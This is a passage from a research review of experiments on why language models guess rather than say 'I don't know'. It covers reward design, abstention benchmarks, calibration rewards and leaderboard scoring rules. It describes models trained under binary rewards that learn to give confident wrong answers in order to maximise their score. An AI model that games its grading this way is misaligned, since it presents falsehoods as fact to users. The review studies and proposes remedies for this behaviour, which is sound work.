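A month later, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention, such as how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the dog's weight isn't given. The researchers also tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Abstention mostly became more common after supervised fine-tuning and then training on preference data, which marks some answers as better than others. It became less common after the last stage, reinforcement learning with a reward based on an automatic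 check. Comparing copies of the same model before and after that stage gives more direct evidence about the reward's effect than comparing unrelated models would, but Kirichenko and colleagues offered the reward as an explanation only as a hypothesis.

Their best-known result is weaker evidence for the grading account. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained on average 24 percent less than the models they were built from. But both got that training through supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by another model, so neither was trained directly on a binary reward. They may have imitated a habit that the other model had learned from its rewards, in which case both accounts would be partly right.

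The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a problem but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (August 2025) likewise reports that such models have an internal sense of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. Their guessing therefore can't all come from failing to notice the difficulty. Gao had predicted that guessing would persist at any scale, and Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained at nearly the same rate.

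However, most of these questions differ from a request for Adam Kalai's birthday. A model can detect from the question alone that the dog's weight is missing, but to decline to give the birthday, it has to detect that its own memory lacks an answer that other people know.

### Changing the reward for abstention

Shi and colleagues also tried a remedy. They had OpenAI's o3-mini make some of the training problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary condition. Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged about 87 percent of the rewrites successful. In a second set of runs, 10 percent of the training problems were unanswerable, and only "I don't know" earned the point on them. On ordinary problems, abstaining still scored no better than a wrong answer.

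With this mixture, Qwen2.5-7B declined 81 percent of the unanswerable word problems and 94 percent of the unanswerable factual questions, compared with 1 percent of each after ordinary training. Llama 3.1 changed almost as much, but the smallest model barely changed on math until 30 percent of its training problems were unanswerable. In most cases, accuracy on ordinary math fell by five points or less. All the answerable test questions were math, so the experiment can't show whether the models would also decline factual questions they could answer.

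Later in September 2025, *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the incentive argument on questions that do have answers. It cites the preprint for that argument, so the experiment came after the explanation. (Its lead author is not the Wei who introduced SimpleQA.) Wei, Yang and colleagues trained copies of one model on the same factual questions and changed only the reward. The binary reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The three-valued reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

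The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answering from memory on the CRAG test set. It also includes two kinds of supervised fine-tuning. One trained the model on the correct answer to every question. The other used "I don't know" as the answer to questions the model had failed to answer in 256 attempts.

| Training added to the released model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
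|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, binary reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, three-valued reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" for unknown questions | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% |

The binary reward eliminated abstention. Compared with the three-valued reward, it produced about 4 more correct answers and 41 more wrong ones per hundred questions. The contrast was the same for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, with 64.5 percent wrong under the binary reward and 8.7 percent under the three-valued reward. Because only the reward differed, this is strong evidence that binary grading in training can cause guessing.

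Fine-tuning on correct answers also eliminated abstention, as the imitation account predicts. It lowered accuracy too, and a model trained this way fell from 83 to 16 percent on grade-school arithmetic. The accuracy loss may therefore have occurred because the model stopped working through problems step by step, not because it forgot facts.

Wei and colleagues then varied the reward for abstaining. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, so a model that is right with probability *p* has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, if it answers. If abstaining scores *a*, answering is better only when *p* is above (1 + *a*)/2. The next table gives this threshold and the results for Llama 3.1, this time with search results in the prompt.

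| Score for abstaining | Confidence above which answering pays | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (binary) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wrong answers fall with every increase in the score for abstaining. The results also provide a rough check on whether the models followed the thresholds. Raising the score from −1 to −0.5 turned 15.2 answers per hundred into abstentions. If the models otherwise knew the same things, each of those answers should have had a 0 to 25 percent chance of being right, and about 17 percent of them were right. For the next step the range is 25 to 50 percent, but only about 13 percent of the answers that became abstentions were right. For the last step the range is 50 to 75 percent, and about 63 percent were right. Two of the three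 steps therefore agree with the theory. Each row comes from a separate training run, so differences in what the models learned may also have affected these figures.

### How guessing spreads to questions the model cannot answer

Guessing has only a tiny advantage when a question asks for something like an unknown birthday. The difficulty is easier to see in the TruthRL experiments, where the training method samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

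If a group contains three wrong answers and one abstention, all four score −1 under the binary reward, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from them. Under the three-valued reward the average is −0.75, so the abstention is above average and becomes more likely. If the group instead contains one correct answer, two wrong ones and an abstention, the binary reward makes the correct answer more likely and discourages the abstention exactly as much as each wrong answer.

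A binary reward of this kind therefore discourages abstention only on questions that the model sometimes gets right. If the model also stops abstaining on questions it never gets right, that behavior must have generalized from the questions it sometimes gets right. Wei and colleagues found this on a set of hard questions that almost none of their models answered correctly. The model trained with the binary reward answered nearly all of them wrong, while the one trained with the three-valued reward answered 15.5 percent wrong and abstained on the rest.

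This result and the spread of guessing from math to factual questions in Shi and colleagues' experiments make the grading explanation of invented birthdays more plausible. Observation 1 shows only that guessing is the best policy, while these results show that models can learn to guess on some questions and then do so on others where guessing earns almost no reward. The evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters, each trained with a single reward. Chatbot developers combine several rewards, some of which may favor abstention.

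The same experiments support Schulman's view that imitation can teach a model to say "I don't know" but not when to say it. After being fine-tuned to answer "I don't know" to factual questions it couldn't answer, a model declined 91.3 percent of grade-school arithmetic problems and got 2.4 percent right. With the three-valued reward, it got 84.6 percent right. Giving the reward function a list, made before training, of questions the model couldn't answer brought no further benefit. Wei and colleagues think this is because the model's knowledge changed during training.

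### Rewarding honest confidence

A model that can only answer or abstain has to hide much of what it knows about its own uncertainty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a paper first circulated in July, trained a model to give an answer together with a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Their reward is

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the quality of forecasts. An answer given with confidence 0.8 earns 0.96 if it is correct and −0.64 if it is wrong.

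If an answer is right with probability *p*, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting *q* = *p*, which gives *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². Since *p*² grows with *p*, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Some penalties for bad forecasts, such as a logarithmic one, lack this property. With that penalty, an honest answer with a 50 percent chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so the model would do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which would earn 0.

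Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 20,000 questions with supporting paragraphs. Some questions lacked the paragraphs needed to answer them. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error, same kind of question | Accuracy, six other test sets | Calibration error, six other test sets |
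|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The binary reward lowered calibration error on the kind of question used in training, probably because accuracy rose toward the high confidence the model already stated, but it harmed calibration on other questions. Asking the model trained with the binary reward to reflect on its uncertainty reduced its error on the training task only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement seen with the calibration reward came from the reward rather than the prompt.

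This experiment measures confidence rather than abstention. Under the calibration reward, a model with no information about a birthday still gains slightly by naming a date, but it should add that its confidence is about 0.3 percent. Without that number, the user would receive a falsehood presented as fact.

The paper says that a binary reward encourages overconfident guessing because it penalizes abstentions and wrong answers identically. Its current text cites work from November 2025, so that wording may have been written after the preprint by Kalai and colleagues. But a proposal to move beyond binary rewards dates from July 2025, which suggests that the concern arose independently of that preprint.

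### Which scoring rule favors a cautious model

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues put SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 for *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The experiment, which involved no training, tested which scoring rules would favor adding a simple method for reducing hallucination. The model answers each question twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer. Otherwise, the user gets "I don't know".

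The researchers scored the answers with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 per error. In one condition, the prompt contained only the question, and they applied every penalty to the same set of answers. In the other, which they call an open rubric, the prompt stated the scoring rule as an equivalent partial credit for abstaining. The table gives the average score without and then with the consistency check.

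| Model | No penalty, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

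(The notes that accompany the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper Evaluating large language models for accuracy*, list GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5, with the same total cost of $2,778.56. The second row may therefore describe that later model.)

The consistency check lowers accuracy, the score in the first column, for all four models. With a penalty of 1, the check raises the score for all four, whether or not the prompt states the rule, so the penalty alone is enough to reverse the ranking. In the third column the check raises the score even without a penalty, but the researchers used a different procedure there. Abstaining could earn nothing, so the model chose the better of its two answers instead of declining. That column therefore shows only that a second attempt can improve accuracy.

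At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score means that a model got fewer than 75 percent of its attempted answers right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90 percent at a penalty of 9. Under the rule stated in the prompts, answering was worthwhile only above those confidence levels, so the models were overconfident. In all but one case they abstained more as the threshold rose, but not by enough. With the rule stated, the consistency check raised the scores at these penalties too.

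Part of this result follows from arithmetic. Replacing some answers with "I don't know" can hardly raise accuracy, and with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it raises the score whenever more than half of the withheld answers were wrong. The experiment also measured the size of the effect. For GPT-5, the check withheld about 37 answers per hundred questions, of which about 7 were right and 30 wrong. Across the four models, it lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points, enough to matter to a developer who competes on accuracy.

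The experiment therefore supports one step of the claim about selection, that developers who judge models by accuracy have a reason to reject a method that makes their models more reliable. The researchers used finished models and changed only the prompts and scores, so the experiment can't show that developers have rejected such methods for this reason, or that past grading made these models guess.

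A smaller test with GPT-5-mini and o4-mini shows how strongly an instruction can affect guessing. With only the question in the prompt, GPT-5-mini declined 63.2 percent of the questions and was less accurate than o4-mini. When the prompt said that only correct answers earned credit, GPT-5-mini declined 1.5 percent. Its accuracy rose from 16.0 to 21.8 percent, above o4-mini's 20.2, while its errors rose from 20.8 to 76.7 percent. About 9 percent of the additional answers were right. That rate is low but far higher than for blind guesses at a birthday, so models can gain several points by guessing even on obscure facts.

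This flexibility also raises a doubt about open rubrics. Users rarely say how confident they want a model to be, so a model could learn to be careful when a prompt states a penalty and keep guessing when it doesn't. Kalai and colleagues concede that questions without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use. They reply that people also guess more on exams than in everyday life, and that a visible scoring rule lets a model tell the two situations apart. The experiment does not test whether models trained this way would be more careful in ordinary conversation.

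### Abstention in released models

If the grading account is right, penalizing errors on the main leaderboards should lead developers to release models that guess less. The *Nature* experiment provides a baseline. With a penalty of 1, the score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the published scores imply the following rates for prompts without a scoring rule. Rounding may put these rates off by a point or two.

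| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |

These rates seem at first to fit the grading explanation. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* cites Google's Gemini 3 announcement as an example of presenting SimpleQA accuracy as a headline result, and Gemini 3 Pro almost never abstained. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported a score that deducts a point for each wrong answer, and the Claude model in the experiment abstained most often.

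However, the timing does not support a causal reading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 35 percent of SimpleQA in 2024, about the same share as Claude Opus 4.5, so Anthropic's models were cautious well before the company published that score. GPT-5 and Grok 4 came out before the September 2025 preprint, so it can't have influenced them. The largest rise in abstention, from o4-mini to GPT-5-mini, also came before the preprint. Developers can evidently make a model much more cautious without a change in the leaderboards, since those in the survey still gave almost no credit for abstaining at that point.

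The prediction concerns what happens after the main leaderboards change, so none of this refutes it. A deduction in one company's own report is a much smaller incentive. A proper test would follow successive models from several developers before and after a major leaderboard began to penalize errors. It would have to measure wrong answers on questions outside that leaderboard, with no scoring rule in the prompt, to check that the models had not merely learned to take the new test.

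### Varying unknown facts and the reward together

Fine-tuning experiments change what a model learns about unknown facts, and reward experiments change how much it is rewarded for abstaining. A researcher would have to vary both in the same model to compare the two causes.

The researcher would first test a base model to find which questions it can't answer. One copy would then be trained on questions the base model can already answer, and another on the same number of questions, half of which it can't. Both training sets would need the same few examples of "I don't know", because reinforcement learning can't reward a response that the model never gives. This training would stop early, before the unfamiliar answers damaged older knowledge. Each copy would then go through two separate versions of reinforcement learning. Both versions would give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong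 one, but abstaining would earn 0 in one version and 0.75 in the other. Finally, the researcher would test all four resulting models on questions that the base model couldn't answer and that appeared in neither stage of training.

| Facts in fine-tuning | Credit for abstaining | If imitation is the main cause | If grading is the main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known only | None | Few guesses | Many guesses |
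| Known only | 0.75 | Few guesses | Few guesses |
| Half unknown | None | Many guesses | Many guesses |
| Half unknown | 0.75 | Many guesses at first, fewer as reinforcement learning continues | Few guesses |

The accounts disagree most in the first row. They make similar predictions in the last row, because Schulman and Goldberg also expected a suitable reward to correct what fine-tuning had taught. Gao's version of the imitation account complicates the first row, since it predicts guessing whenever the demonstrators nearly always answer, even if the model knows every fact in the examples. To distinguish it from the grading account, the researcher would also have to test the models before reinforcement learning. Gao's argument implies that the models would already be guessing, while the grading account implies that guessing would increase during reinforcement learning.

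The pretraining account predicts no difference between the four models, because they share a base model. It does predict that a model that rarely guesses will no longer be calibrated to the pretraining text, which the researcher could check by comparing the model's output with that text. If imitation and grading both contribute, guessing should be most common in the third row, and the gaps between the rows would show how much each adds.

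None of the published experiments described here fills in the whole table. In 2024, Katie Kang and colleagues varied the answers to unfamiliar questions and the reward for abstaining, but in separate experiments. Wei and colleagues come closer, since they started every run from the same released model and drew the questions from the same source. But each run used either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and they did not vary the share of unknown facts.

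One of their runs does resemble the first row. It used Llama 3.1, which belongs to a family of models for which Meta reportedly chose fine-tuning examples that agreed with what the models had learned in pretraining. After reinforcement learning with a binary reward, the model stopped abstaining entirely, as the grading account predicts. But before that training, the released model already answered 44.5 percent of the questions incorrectly and abstained on only 15.4 percent. The experiment can't show whether this earlier tendency to guess came from pretraining, imitation or a reward that Meta had used.
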